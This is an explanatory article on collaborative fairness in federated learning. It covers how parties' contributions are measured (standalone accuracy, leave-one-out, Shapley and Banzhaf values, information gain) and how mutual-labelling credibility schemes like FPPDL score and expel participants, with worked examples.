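# Collaborative fairness in joint deep learning: how each party's contribution is measured and why it is hard

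## Joint training on private data, and why equal rewards seem unfair

Collaborative fairness is the requirement that, when several organisations train a machine-learning model together, those who contribute more to the training receive more in return, usually a more accurate version of the model. The idea is part of the study of federated learning, a family of methods that let banks, hospitals or phone owners jointly train a neural network without sharing their data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the function's predictions fit a set of examples. Standard federated learning gives every participant, or party, the same finished model, whatever each contributed. The first schemes to change this appeared between 2019 and 2021.

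Parties join such projects because their own data are often too few or too uniform to train a good model. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial of federated learning with 13 financial institutions. The joint model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned a second phase with real ones. Five banks in Singapore have instead begun pooling their records to spot scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Federated learning is meant for cases where law, confidentiality or rivalry prevent pooling.

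### One round of training

The name and the most common algorithm, federated averaging, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A central server coordinates the work without ever receiving the raw data. One round goes like this:

1. The parties download the current joint model from the server.
2. Each party trains that model further on its own examples. It takes them in small batches and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
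3. Each party sends the server its update. As the tutorial *Federated Learning* (2021) explains, this is typically the difference between the new parameters and the old ones, not the new parameters themselves.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to parties with more examples, and adds the result to the joint model. The next round starts from there.

If party $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and sends the update $\Delta w_k$, the joint model moves from $w_t$ to

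$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta w_k .$$

The sum on the right is the aggregate update. For example, suppose a parameter is 0.50 and three parties have 600, 300 and 100 examples. Their updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.40. The aggregate update is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.07, so the parameter moves to 0.57. The party with 600 examples had the largest weight, but all three parties download the same 0.57.

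McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. A scheme that gives different models to different parties therefore loses some of this benefit, because the parties no longer start each round from the same parameters.

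Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. In the cross-device setting, the parties are up to ten billion phones or sensors, and each will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, they are typically 2 to 100 organisations, each with a fixed identity and able to take part round after round. Collaborative fairness is mostly a cross-silo concern, because companies have competitors and because it is much easier to keep a running score for a party that comes back.

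### Private data, tests and noise

A standalone model is the model a party gets by training only on its own data. A party should expect joint training to give it a model at least this good, and many papers also use the standalone model's accuracy as a rough measure of how good the party's data are. To measure accuracy, someone needs a validation set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training and used only for testing. Getting one is routine in ordinary machine learning but awkward in federated learning, because the server has no data of its own and the parties chose federated learning to avoid handing theirs over.

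The parties' data also differ in kind. Researchers call data non-identically distributed when classes, features or quality vary systematically from party to party. Avent and colleagues give the examples of kangaroos, which appear only in Australia or in zoos, and handwriting, where people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. The amount of data can also vary enormously. These differences affect how much a contribution is worth to each party. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) trained classifiers on handwriting data from two parties, keeping the total number of examples fixed and changing only the mix. The first party's error fell steadily as more of the examples came from its own distribution, so the other party's examples were worth less to it than the same number of its own.

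Keeping the raw data local does not make them fully private, because a model update can reveal the examples used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words a user typed.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that an output reveals little about any single record. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

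$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent. The guarantee weakens with each release. Under the basic composition rule, the values of $\epsilon$ add up, so ten such releases give $\epsilon = 1$, and one record can then multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 2.7. Adding more noise strengthens privacy but makes the model less accurate.

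Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the parties' updates without seeing any individual update. In the simplest version, two parties agree on a secret random number, then one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If the updates are 3 and 5 and the secret is 40, the server receives 43 and −35, and can recover only the total, 8. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists secure aggregation among the components of the two companies' fraud-detection system. The method also makes fairness harder to achieve, because the server cannot easily judge an update it cannot see.

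### The large bank and the free-rider

Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2019) motivate *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* with the example of several banks that want to predict the creditworthiness of small and medium-sized firms. A large bank has more data and could contribute most, but the smaller banks would receive the same model and could use it to take some of the large bank's customers. So the large bank may stay out, or join and train on its poorer data, and either choice makes the joint model worse.

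The example of a bank refusing to join is hypothetical. Swift's trial suggests that banks will cooperate, at least against fraud, which threatens them all. Cooperation is harder in credit scoring because a better model directly helps one lender win business from another. The example does not show how often rivalry keeps parties out, which is an empirical question.

The second worry is the free-rider, a party that takes the joint model but contributes nothing useful. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an example with three parties. A has data and a standalone model with 90% accuracy, B has data and a standalone model with 80% accuracy, and C has neither data nor a model. When C has to send an update, it sends random numbers or numbers crafted not to disturb the training. All three parties still receive the same joint model at the end.

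Suppose this model reaches 92%. Then A has gained 2 percentage points, B has gained 12, and C has obtained a 92% model by contributing only random numbers. A, the party with the best data, therefore has the least reason to take part. Detecting a party like C is a separate problem. Lyu and colleagues add that a weak contributor isn't necessarily cheating. It may follow the rules but have little data, or data unlike everyone else's. They still think it reasonable for the others to give such a party a low rating, or even to isolate it, which is much more debatable than refusing C.

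Procaccia and colleagues use a small game to show how free-riding can become stable even among parties that need a good model. Alice and Bob must each be able to recognise two kinds of case. With one choice of the example's parameter, the first kind makes up 98% of Alice's cases and 2% of Bob's, and the shares are reversed for the second. If each labels one example and they pool the two, they cover both kinds with a probability of about 96%. If Bob labels nothing, Alice has to keep drawing examples until her rare kind appears, which takes about 50 draws on average. Neither then has a reason to change, because Bob gets what he needs without labelling anything and Alice would miss the target if she stopped early.

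Under the standard protocol, the joint model is a non-excludable public good, meaning that once it exists nobody can be kept from its benefits. This is a design choice, because a server can send one party a weaker model than another. Another option is payment. Procaccia and colleagues pay each party an amount equal to the cost of the examples it supplies. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) starts from the observation that competitors may have no incentive to contribute all their data, and lets each party adjust the amount from round to round.

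### What collaborative fairness asks for

*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives the definition that later work follows: a party that contributes a lot should end up with a better-performing model than one that contributes little. The paper measures fairness by the correlation between parties' contributions and their final accuracies. The definition has changed little in recent work. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) treats the model as the core reward and requires each party's final performance to reflect its actual contribution, while *CoRe-Fed* (2026) refers more broadly to higher rewards for those who contribute more.

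The definition concerns each party's final accuracy, not how much accuracy it gains. In the three-party example, a fair scheme might give A a model with 92% accuracy, B one with 85% and C nothing. This ranks the parties correctly, but B has still gained 5 points to A's 2. A is clearly better off than under equal sharing if it cares about its lead over B, which equal sharing erased, but no better off if it cares only about its own progress.

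In machine learning, "fairness" more often means that a model should not treat demographic groups differently. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) uses two standard measures of this. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive outcome, such as an approved loan. The equalised odds gap is the largest difference between groups in the rates of true and false positives. Both measures concern the people the model makes predictions about, whereas collaborative fairness concerns the organisations that trained it. A group of banks could divide the rewards of a credit model fairly among themselves even if the model turned down one ethnic group far too often.

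Closer to home, and easier to confuse with it, is the aim of making accuracy uniform across parties. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call a model fairer if it performs more evenly across the devices in the network. Ordinary federated learning minimises a weighted average of the parties' losses $F_k$, the loss being a measure of error. Their method, q-FFL, minimises

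$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k^{\,q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the party's ordinary weight and $q$ sets the strength of the correction. In effect each party's pull on the model is multiplied by $F_k^{\,q}$. With $q = 1$, a party with twice the loss pulls twice as hard, and with $q = 2$ four times. In their experiments this cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average and left the mean accuracy the same. Here the aim is to bring the badly served parties up towards the rest. Collaborative fairness wants a gap between parties wherever their contributions differ, so the two can pull in opposite directions. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions of fairness in the field, including one about how long parties wait for their payments, and it is worth checking which one a paper has in mind.

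### The case for one shared model

There are good reasons to give every party the same model. A trained model costs nothing to copy, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so giving one party a worse version hurts that party without improving anyone else's model. If the parties are hospitals, the loss falls on patients at the small one. On the practical side, Avent and colleagues note that a single model can serve parties that have no data, and that people can inspect it by hand before it is used.

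Whether equal rewards seem fair depends on why contributions differ. In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) imagine two hospitals, one of which has less data. If that hospital is small and poor, or has suffered from discrimination and unequal access to technology, joint training should narrow the gap. If the two are equally rich but one spent far more of its budget on collecting good data, equal results would fail to recognise its effort. They call the first aim egalitarian fairness and the second proportional fairness, and note that no arrangement can satisfy both.

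Their analysis also shows that parties sharing one model can get unequal results. In their example, two parties each estimate an average, then combine their estimates, weighted by sample size. With 6 and 20 samples, and the levels of noise and of difference between the parties that they chose, the expected error is 1.57 for the smaller party and 0.491 for the larger. The larger party dominates the average, so the shared model suits it better. By the same formula, training alone would give them errors of about 1.67 and 0.50, so both gain from sharing, but the larger party gains only slightly. If the larger party has 40 samples instead, the smaller party's error rises to 1.73, and it would do better alone.

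Whether equal sharing is the better policy therefore depends largely on how the strong parties would respond to it. If they would join anyway, out of public duty or because the problem hurts them all, weakening other parties' models does harm with no benefit. If they would leave or hold back their best data, everyone would get a worse model. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, object to equal sharing among self-interested competitors, and give the example of clinical trial data, which is slow and expensive to collect. For a public health network, equal sharing could reasonably be the default.

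Where the parties do decide to reward by contribution, someone has to carry out five steps:

1. **Define** what counts as a contribution.
2. **Initialise** a score for each party before joint training begins.
3. **Update** the scores as the parties' updates come in.
4. **Reward** each party with a better or worse model according to its score.
5. **Check** that the scores follow real contribution and not noise.

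## Deciding what counts as a contribution

Suppose three parties want to train a model together. A and B hold the same data, and C holds different data. Training on A's or B's data alone raises accuracy by 60 percentage points over an untrained model, and training on C's alone raises it by 30. Combining A's and B's data still raises it by only 60, because the two sets are identical, but combining either with C's raises it by 90, as does combining all three. Defining a contribution is difficult because C can rank last, first or level with the others, depending on the definition.

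In the formulas below, a coalition is any group of parties, $v(S)$ is the value of the data that coalition $S$ holds, and $N$ is the full group of $n$ parties.

### Judging each party by itself

The easiest way to measure a party's contribution is to count its data, either as its share of the examples, $n_i/n$, which federated averaging already uses as a weight, or as the number of classes it holds. Neither count requires training a model. But mislabeled examples count as much as correctly labeled ones, and two parties with the same records would each get full credit for them. The server also cannot check the counts, because the records never leave the parties.

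Standalone accuracy, $v(\{i\})$, is a better guide to data quality, because a party with many wrong labels will train a poor model. Xu and Lyu use it, reasoning that a party with a larger and better dataset should be able to contribute more. It also does not depend on the reward scheme, which makes it convenient for experiments. In the example, A and B score 60 each, and C ranks last with 30.

Standalone accuracy doesn't measure how a party's data relate to everyone else's. In one of Xu and Lyu's experiments, five parties hold equally many images of handwritten digits, but the first has only one of the ten digits, and the others have three, five, seven and ten. A model trained on a single digit will give every image the same label and get about a tenth of a balanced test right. The low score is reasonable here, because the last party has all ten digits. If the first party were the only one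 with its digit, the others would need its data to learn that digit, but its standalone accuracy would be just as low.

A third measure concerns willingness. In the 2019 scheme of Lyu and colleagues, each party trains a generator that produces synthetic examples resembling its own data, and releases some of them. Its sharing level is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{u_i}{|D_i|},$$

where $u_i$ is the number of samples it releases and $|D_i|$ the size of its dataset. A hospital with 1,000 records that releases 200 samples has a sharing level of 0.2. One with 100,000 records that releases 1,000 samples has a level of 0.01, although it released five times as many. The measure therefore credits openness relative to means. It contains no information about quality, and Lyu and colleagues combine it with a separate test of how well each party's model performs.

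A party's openness can also change how useful its data are. In a three-party experiment in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024), one party weakened its privacy guarantee by adding less noise. Its Shapley value (a measure explained below) rose, and the other parties' values fell. This result depended on a statistical method that accounts for the added noise. Without that method, the party's valuation fell when it gave up more privacy.

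### Removing one party

The leave-one-out value is the performance that the group loses when one party leaves:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

If A leaves, B and C still reach 90, so A's value is 90 − 90 = 0, and so is B's. If C leaves, A and B reach only 60, so C's value is 30 and C now ranks first. These scores correctly measure how much the group loses when one party leaves, but they are a bad basis for rewards. A and B could each conclude that they may as well leave, and if both did, the group would lose 60 points.

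Ghorbani and Zou (2019), whose *What is your data worth?* did most to bring such measures into machine learning, tried to find wrongly labelled training examples by looking for those with the lowest values. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well with one kind of model, but with two others they did about as well as inspecting examples at random. Removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes a model, but removing a whole party's data changes it more, so the result probably understates how well leave-one-out works for parties.

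Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe practical advantages of leave-one-out values. They require only one model for the full group and one with each party left out, so 20 parties need 21 models, even though they can form more than a million coalitions. The ranking of parties also stays the same if the performance metric is rescaled, for example by squaring it, whereas the Shapley ranking can change.

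### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the problem with duplicates by imagining that the parties join one after another. It records how much each adds on arrival and averages this over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ runs through all the orders and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the coalition already present when party $i$ arrives. Three parties can join in six orders:

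| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three parties now have the same score. A and B split the credit for the data they both hold, so A's score depends on whether B takes part. If B had never joined, A would have scored 60.

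The usual argument for the Shapley value is that, as *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes, it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms:

- **Null player.** A party that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Linearity.** If performance is the sum of two scores, such as results on two test examples, a party's value is the sum of its values for each.
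- **Efficiency.** The parties' values add up to the value of the full group.

The uniqueness result is only as convincing as its axioms. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), researchers generally treat the null-player and symmetry axioms as essential, but some dispute the other two. Efficiency matters when there is a fixed sum of money to divide, which is not the case when the reward is a model that can be copied freely. Dropping efficiency allows a family of measures called semivalues, which includes the leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally and, in the example, also comes to 30 for each party.

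*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions that rule out the simpler measures. Under strict desirability, a party that adds at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to at least one, must get a better reward. Under strict monotonicity, a party whose data become more useful to some coalition, while nothing else gets worse, must get a better reward than before, unless it already has the best model available. Suppose A improves its data so that they are worth 65 alone or with B, while C's coalitions with A, B or both stay at 90. A's leave-one-out value is still 0, but its Shapley value rises from 30 to 32.5. Standalone accuracy would reflect this improvement, but not one that made A's data more useful only in combination with C's.

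These conditions still leave some choice. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* slightly weakens the last two and satisfies the resulting set with a measure that uses the relative gain, $v(S\cup\{i\})/v(S) - 1$, instead of the absolute one. A party that joins first gets zero for that order. If only A and C take part, their ordinary Shapley values are 60 and 30. Under the ratio version, A triples C's 30 points, a relative gain of 2, and C adds half to A's 60, a relative gain of 0.5. Averaging each gain with the zero for joining first gives 1 and 0.25, so A's value is four times C's instead of twice.

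Ghorbani and Zou computed the Shapley value of patient data from each of 22 British health centres for predicting three cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, so adding its patients made the predictions worse on average, whereas a count of patients would have given the centre positive credit. They suspect that Nottingham's patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the whole population, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease did not differ significantly in age from those who stayed healthy.

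Splitting the credit between duplicates also gives parties a reason to create them. If A registers again under another name with the same data, three participants share the 60 points and get 20 each. A collects 40 under its two names, B drops from 30 to 20, and C stays at 30. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes a modified Shapley value under which a party does not gain by copying its data. This value gives less weight to what a party adds to small coalitions, where a copy is most likely to look new. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) instead assumes that each party can submit only one dataset. That limit is easier to enforce among a few known companies than among anonymous phones.

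The exact Shapley value is also hard to compute because it requires measuring the performance of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new party. Most schemes therefore use faster estimates.

### Information gain instead of accuracy

All these formulas need a value $v(S)$ for each coalition, and accuracy is only one way to supply it. Sim and colleagues object that accuracy requires a validation set that all parties accept. They give the example of two private hospitals that predict diabetes together, where one mainly wants good predictions for women and the other for young patients. The hospitals have no obvious way to agree on which patients the validation set should include.

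Their alternative is to measure how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$v(S) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_S).$$

The information gain is how much training on the coalition's data $D_S$ reduces uncertainty, as measured by the entropy $H$. Sim and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide this gain among the parties.

For linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the gain has an explicit formula:

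$$v(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|I + \Sigma_0 X^\top X/\sigma^2\right|,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs, $\Sigma_0$ describes the uncertainty before training and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. In the simplest case, with one parameter, both variances equal to 1 and every input equal to 1, $m$ examples yield $\tfrac12\log_2(1+m)$ bits. Three examples then give 1 bit, 15 give 2 and 63 give 3. Each further example is worth less than the one before.

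The formula for information gain uses the inputs but not the labels. If two parties have the same inputs and the same assumed noise, they get the same value even if one party's labels are all wrong. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* therefore lists information gain among the measures that assume the parties are truthful. Measuring accuracy on a trustworthy validation set would expose the wrong labels.

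More information does not always mean better predictions. In two of Sim and colleagues' experiments, the models that parties received predicted worse than their standalone models about 15% of the time, despite the higher information gain. The method did much worse with an unsuitable type of model. In one comparison on diabetes data, out of at most 750 cases, predictions improved in 631 with a suitable model and in only 388 with an unsuitable one.

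The method also needs a trusted central party to hold everyone's data, an arrangement that federated learning is meant to avoid. For neural networks, Sim and colleagues trained all but the last layer on a public dataset and computed the gain only for the last layer. They say validation accuracy would be preferable if all parties could agree on a validation set, which they consider unlikely.

### Whose test data, and which metric

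Another of Sim and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of test data matters. They divided 800 training examples among several parties in five ways and scored each division with ten validation sets of 200 examples. The parties' shares changed considerably from one validation set to the next, and parties whose data differed most from the validation set got much lower scores. A scheme that scores parties on a validation set, as Lyu and colleagues' 2020 scheme does, therefore favours parties whose data resemble that set.

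Even if the parties agree on the test data, they also have to agree on how to score a model's performance on it. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, computed the Shapley value of training examples in eight public datasets, once with accuracy and once with the F1-score. The F1-score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.95 on BREAST, 0.64 on HEART and −0.47 on CREDIT, where examples that ranked high by one metric tended to rank low by the other.

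With the Banzhaf value, the correlation on CREDIT was 0.87. The Banzhaf value was more stable than the Shapley value on seven of the eight datasets, so much of the instability comes from the Shapley value's weights and not from the metrics alone. These results are for single records. A party's data combine many records, which may make the ranking of parties more stable.

Diehl and Wilson found similar problems in weighting errors and in valuing small coalitions. A common metric for yes-or-no decisions subtracts false positives from true positives, with false positives weighted by how harmful they are. That weight depends on a guess, because a bank may not know whether a bad loan costs it as much as turning away a good customer or 1.5 times as much. Some training methods also fail on very few records, so the evaluator has to decide what value to give coalitions that small. On one credit dataset,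 changing only this decision could move the typical record's payout by about five times the average payout. The problem with small coalitions should matter less for organisations, because even one bank usually has enough records to train a model.

The choice of scale also affects how the parties rank. In the example, squaring every coalition's value would leave the order of the models unchanged, with 90 points still better than 60 and 60 better than 30. But the Shapley values would become 2,400 for A and B and 3,300 for C, which puts C first. Taking square roots instead gives about 3.25 for A and B and 2.99 for C, which puts C last. Squaring suits a business in which the last few points of accuracy earn the most, while square roots suit one in which a rough model already provides most of the value.

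### Goals other than accuracy

A group of parties may also want a model that treats people equally or withstands attacks. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored parties against three such goals as well as accuracy:

- **Fairness** is one minus the demographic parity difference.
- **Reliability** is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise disturbs the input.
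- **Resilience** is the share of correctly classified examples that survive an adversarial attack, a small change to the input computed to cause an error.

The experiments used tabular data, small photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 parties and data spread evenly or unevenly between them. Training lasted ten rounds. Pejo left the first round out of the scores, because the jump from an untrained model would have obscured the later ones, and repeated each experiment five times. The film reviews had no fairness score because they record no sensitive attribute. For the photographs, Pejo created an artificial group by turning 5% of the images in each class grey. Each party got two scores for each goal, one from an estimate of the Shapley value and one from leave-one-out.

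Pejo concludes that contributions to accuracy are largely independent of contributions to the other goals, because the rank correlations are below 0.1 in size "with a few exceptions". This is true of the Shapley estimates with 20 parties, where no correlation exceeded 0.08 in size. With four parties, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, and 11 of the 16 were larger than 0.1 in size. The leave-one-out scores showed stronger correlations even with 20 parties. The strongest, −0.55, was between accuracy and resilience on unevenly distributed photographs.

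A correlation near zero can also come from noise. Most scores varied a lot between repetitions. When the data are spread evenly, the parties are interchangeable, so their scores differ mainly by chance. There is some evidence of a real pattern, though. With four parties and uneven data, reliability and resilience scores had correlations above 0.5, which noise alone would not produce. On the photographs, both properties also fell during training, from about 0.9 to between 0.05 and 0.3, while accuracy rose, so an update that helped accuracy there probably tended to harm the other two. A scheme that rewards accuracy alone could therefore give its best model to a party that made the joint model easier to attack.

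### Worth much to one partner and nothing to another

So far each party has had one score for the whole group. But A gains nothing from training with B, while C gains 60 points. B's Shapley value of 30 describes neither case. The value of party $j$ to party $i$ alone is

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}),$$

and it can differ for every pair.

For this reason, each party in Lyu and colleagues' 2019 scheme keeps a private list of credibility scores for the other parties, rather than sharing a common ranking, and prefers to download updates from the parties with the highest scores. Five parties therefore keep 20 scores in total, whereas a central server would keep five. Lyu and colleagues argue that two parties can help each other only if their data differ but partly overlap. Neither learns anything new if their data are almost identical, as with A and B, and one party's updates are unlikely to improve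 the other's model if their data are completely different.

Whether the claim about completely different data holds depends on what each party wants to predict. In an experiment by Sim and colleagues, three parties had 250 artificial examples each. One feature covered its full range in the first party's data, only the lower half in the second's and only the upper half in the third's. The second and third parties had no overlap on this feature, but their data were highly valuable to each other because value was measured over the whole range. Their Shapley values, 29.24 and 30.78, were not far below the first party's 34.57. The other features did overlap, so the data were not completely different. Still, a hospital that treats only children may have little use for records of adults unless it plans to open an adult ward.

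Lyu and colleagues also conclude that if one party's data differ from everybody else's, all the others should avoid it, and it is reasonable for its credibility to fall. This makes sense if each party only wants to serve its existing customers, but it is a poor rule if the aim is a model that works for people whom most parties rarely see, because the unusual party may be the only one with their data.

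### Whether a true contribution exists

Ghorbani and Zou compute a value for data that depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data, and they do not claim that it is universal. Diehl and Wilson go further and argue that the Shapley axioms make a division fair only if the people concerned agree on how to define and score the hypothetical coalitions. They also show that an evaluator needs little computation to search a set of defensible definitions for the one that most favours a chosen group. Tamine and colleagues, however, accept that a ranking reflects real importance if all valid metrics for the task produce the same ranking.

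The three-party example suggests where such agreement is possible. If one party adds at least as much as another to every coalition, it cannot rank lower by standalone accuracy, leave-one-out value or Shapley value, and no rescaling of the metric can change that. This is why A and B always tie, and why a free-rider that adds nothing to any coalition can never rank above a party whose data never do harm. A and C do not meet this condition, because A is worth more alone (60 points against 30) but C is worth more to B (30 points against 0). Which of them contributed more depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each comparison.

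That decision benefits some parties at the expense of others. A company in A's position will prefer standalone accuracy, and one in C's position will prefer leave-one-out. The parties should therefore agree on the test data, the metric and the formula before anyone sees a score.

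## Setting scores before training starts

Once the parties agree on what counts as a contribution, each one needs a first score before anyone sends an update. A validation set would make this easy, but the parties may not have one they all trust. Two early schemes have the parties test each other instead: FPPDL, which Lyu and colleagues published in 2019, and FDPDDL, which they presented in *How to Democratise and Protect AI*. In both, each party produces synthetic samples, the others label them, and a party earns credibility when its labels match the majority's.

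### How mutual labelling works

The first stage of both schemes goes like this:

1. Each party trains a standalone model and a generator of synthetic samples on its own data.
2. Party $i$ releases $u_i$ synthetic samples without labels.
3. Every other party labels the samples with its standalone model and sends the labels back. Party $i$ labels them too.
4. For each sample, party $i$ takes the most common label as the right one. It then counts the labels $m_j$ on which party $j$ agrees with this majority.
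5. Party $i$ divides each party's share of matches, $m_j/u_i$, by the sum of the shares on its list, so that the scores add up to 1.
6. Party $i$ reports every party whose score is below a threshold. If most parties report the same one, the group expels it, and the rest repeat step 5 without it.

The credibility that party $i$ gives party $j$ is therefore

$$c_i^j=\frac{m_j/u_i}{\sum_{k\neq i} m_k/u_i},$$

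and the threshold in FPPDL is

$$c_{th}=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{|C|-1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of parties still in the group. An equal share of the list would be $1/(|C|-1)$. A party thus falls below the threshold if it matches fewer than two thirds as many labels as the average party on the list.

The generator is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Only the second network sees the real data, so only its training needs added noise. Anything computed from a differentially private output is also differentially private, so the images have the same guarantee. For handwritten digits, this guarantee was $\epsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With $\epsilon = 4$, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 55, which is fairly weak protection.

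The privacy guarantee may be weaker than $\epsilon = 4$ suggests. Each party had only 600 images, too few to train a good generator within the privacy budget, so it expanded them to 60,000 by rotating them by up to a degree and shifting them by up to 1% of their width or height. On images 32 pixels wide, that shift is about a third of a pixel. For census and hospital records, FDPDDL repeated each record 100 times. If the guarantee covers only one of the 60,000 copies, the standard bound for all 100 copies of an original image is $\epsilon = 400$, which guarantees practically nothing. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the figure of 4 does not show that. In FPPDL, the returned labels have no formal protection because they come from standalone models trained without noise.

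### A worked example

Suppose four parties want to recognise the ten digits. Party 1 has 600 images and a sharing level of 0.1, so it releases 60 synthetic samples. Party 2 matches the majority on 54 of them and party 3 on 48. Party 4 has no data and returns random labels, so it matches about one in ten, or 6.

The shares are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, which add up to 1.80. Dividing each share by this sum gives scores of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Party 4's score of 0.06 is below the threshold of 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, so party 1 reports it. If parties 2 and 3 get similar results with their own samples, three of the four parties report party 4 and the group expels it. The two remaining scores on party 1's list become 0.53 and 0.47, and the threshold rises to 0.33.

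The test works well here because there are ten possible answers. If the question were yes or no, a party guessing at random would match about 30 of the 60 labels and score 30/132, or 0.227, just above the threshold. FDPDDL is more lenient because its threshold is two thirds of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of parties, including the one that keeps the list. With four parties, the threshold is 0.167. Even if parties 2 and 3 matched every label, the guesser would score 0.20 and stay in. Two of the four datasets in the FDPDDL experiments had yes-or-no questions, namely whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

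### The honest specialist

Suppose an honest party has data on only two of the ten digits. Its standalone model was trained on just those two, so it labels every image as one of them. If the samples are evenly spread across the digits, the model labels its own two correctly and the other eight incorrectly, and matches 12 of 60. The party's score is 0.20/1.90, or 0.105, so the others expel it, as they did the guesser.

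A specialist does even worse if no other party has its digits. Party 1's generator cannot produce images of digits party 1 has never seen, so the specialist matches none of the samples.

| Party 4 | Labels matched | Party 2's score | Party 3's score | Party 4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Has two digits that others also have | 12 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.105 |
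| Has two digits that nobody else has | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |

The party with irreplaceable data therefore ranks below one with no data. Releasing images of its own two digits does not help it either, because it has only one of the four votes and any two parties that make the same mistake will outvote it.

Lyu and colleagues defend such low scores by arguing that the other parties gain little from a party whose data are unlike theirs. This argument has some merit, because in both schemes a party adds the updates it receives directly to its own parameters. An update computed from examples of only two digits tends to push a model towards answering with those two, so adding many such updates could make the recipient worse at recognising the other eight.

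But the defence does not apply to the specialist with 12 matches. It shares two digits with the other parties, and Lyu and colleagues look for partial overlap in a useful partner. It might have thousands of good images of digits that the others often misread. Lyu and colleagues also advise parties with almost identical data to avoid each other, but such parties usually give the same labels, so the credibility formula makes them score each other highly as long as the majority agrees with them.

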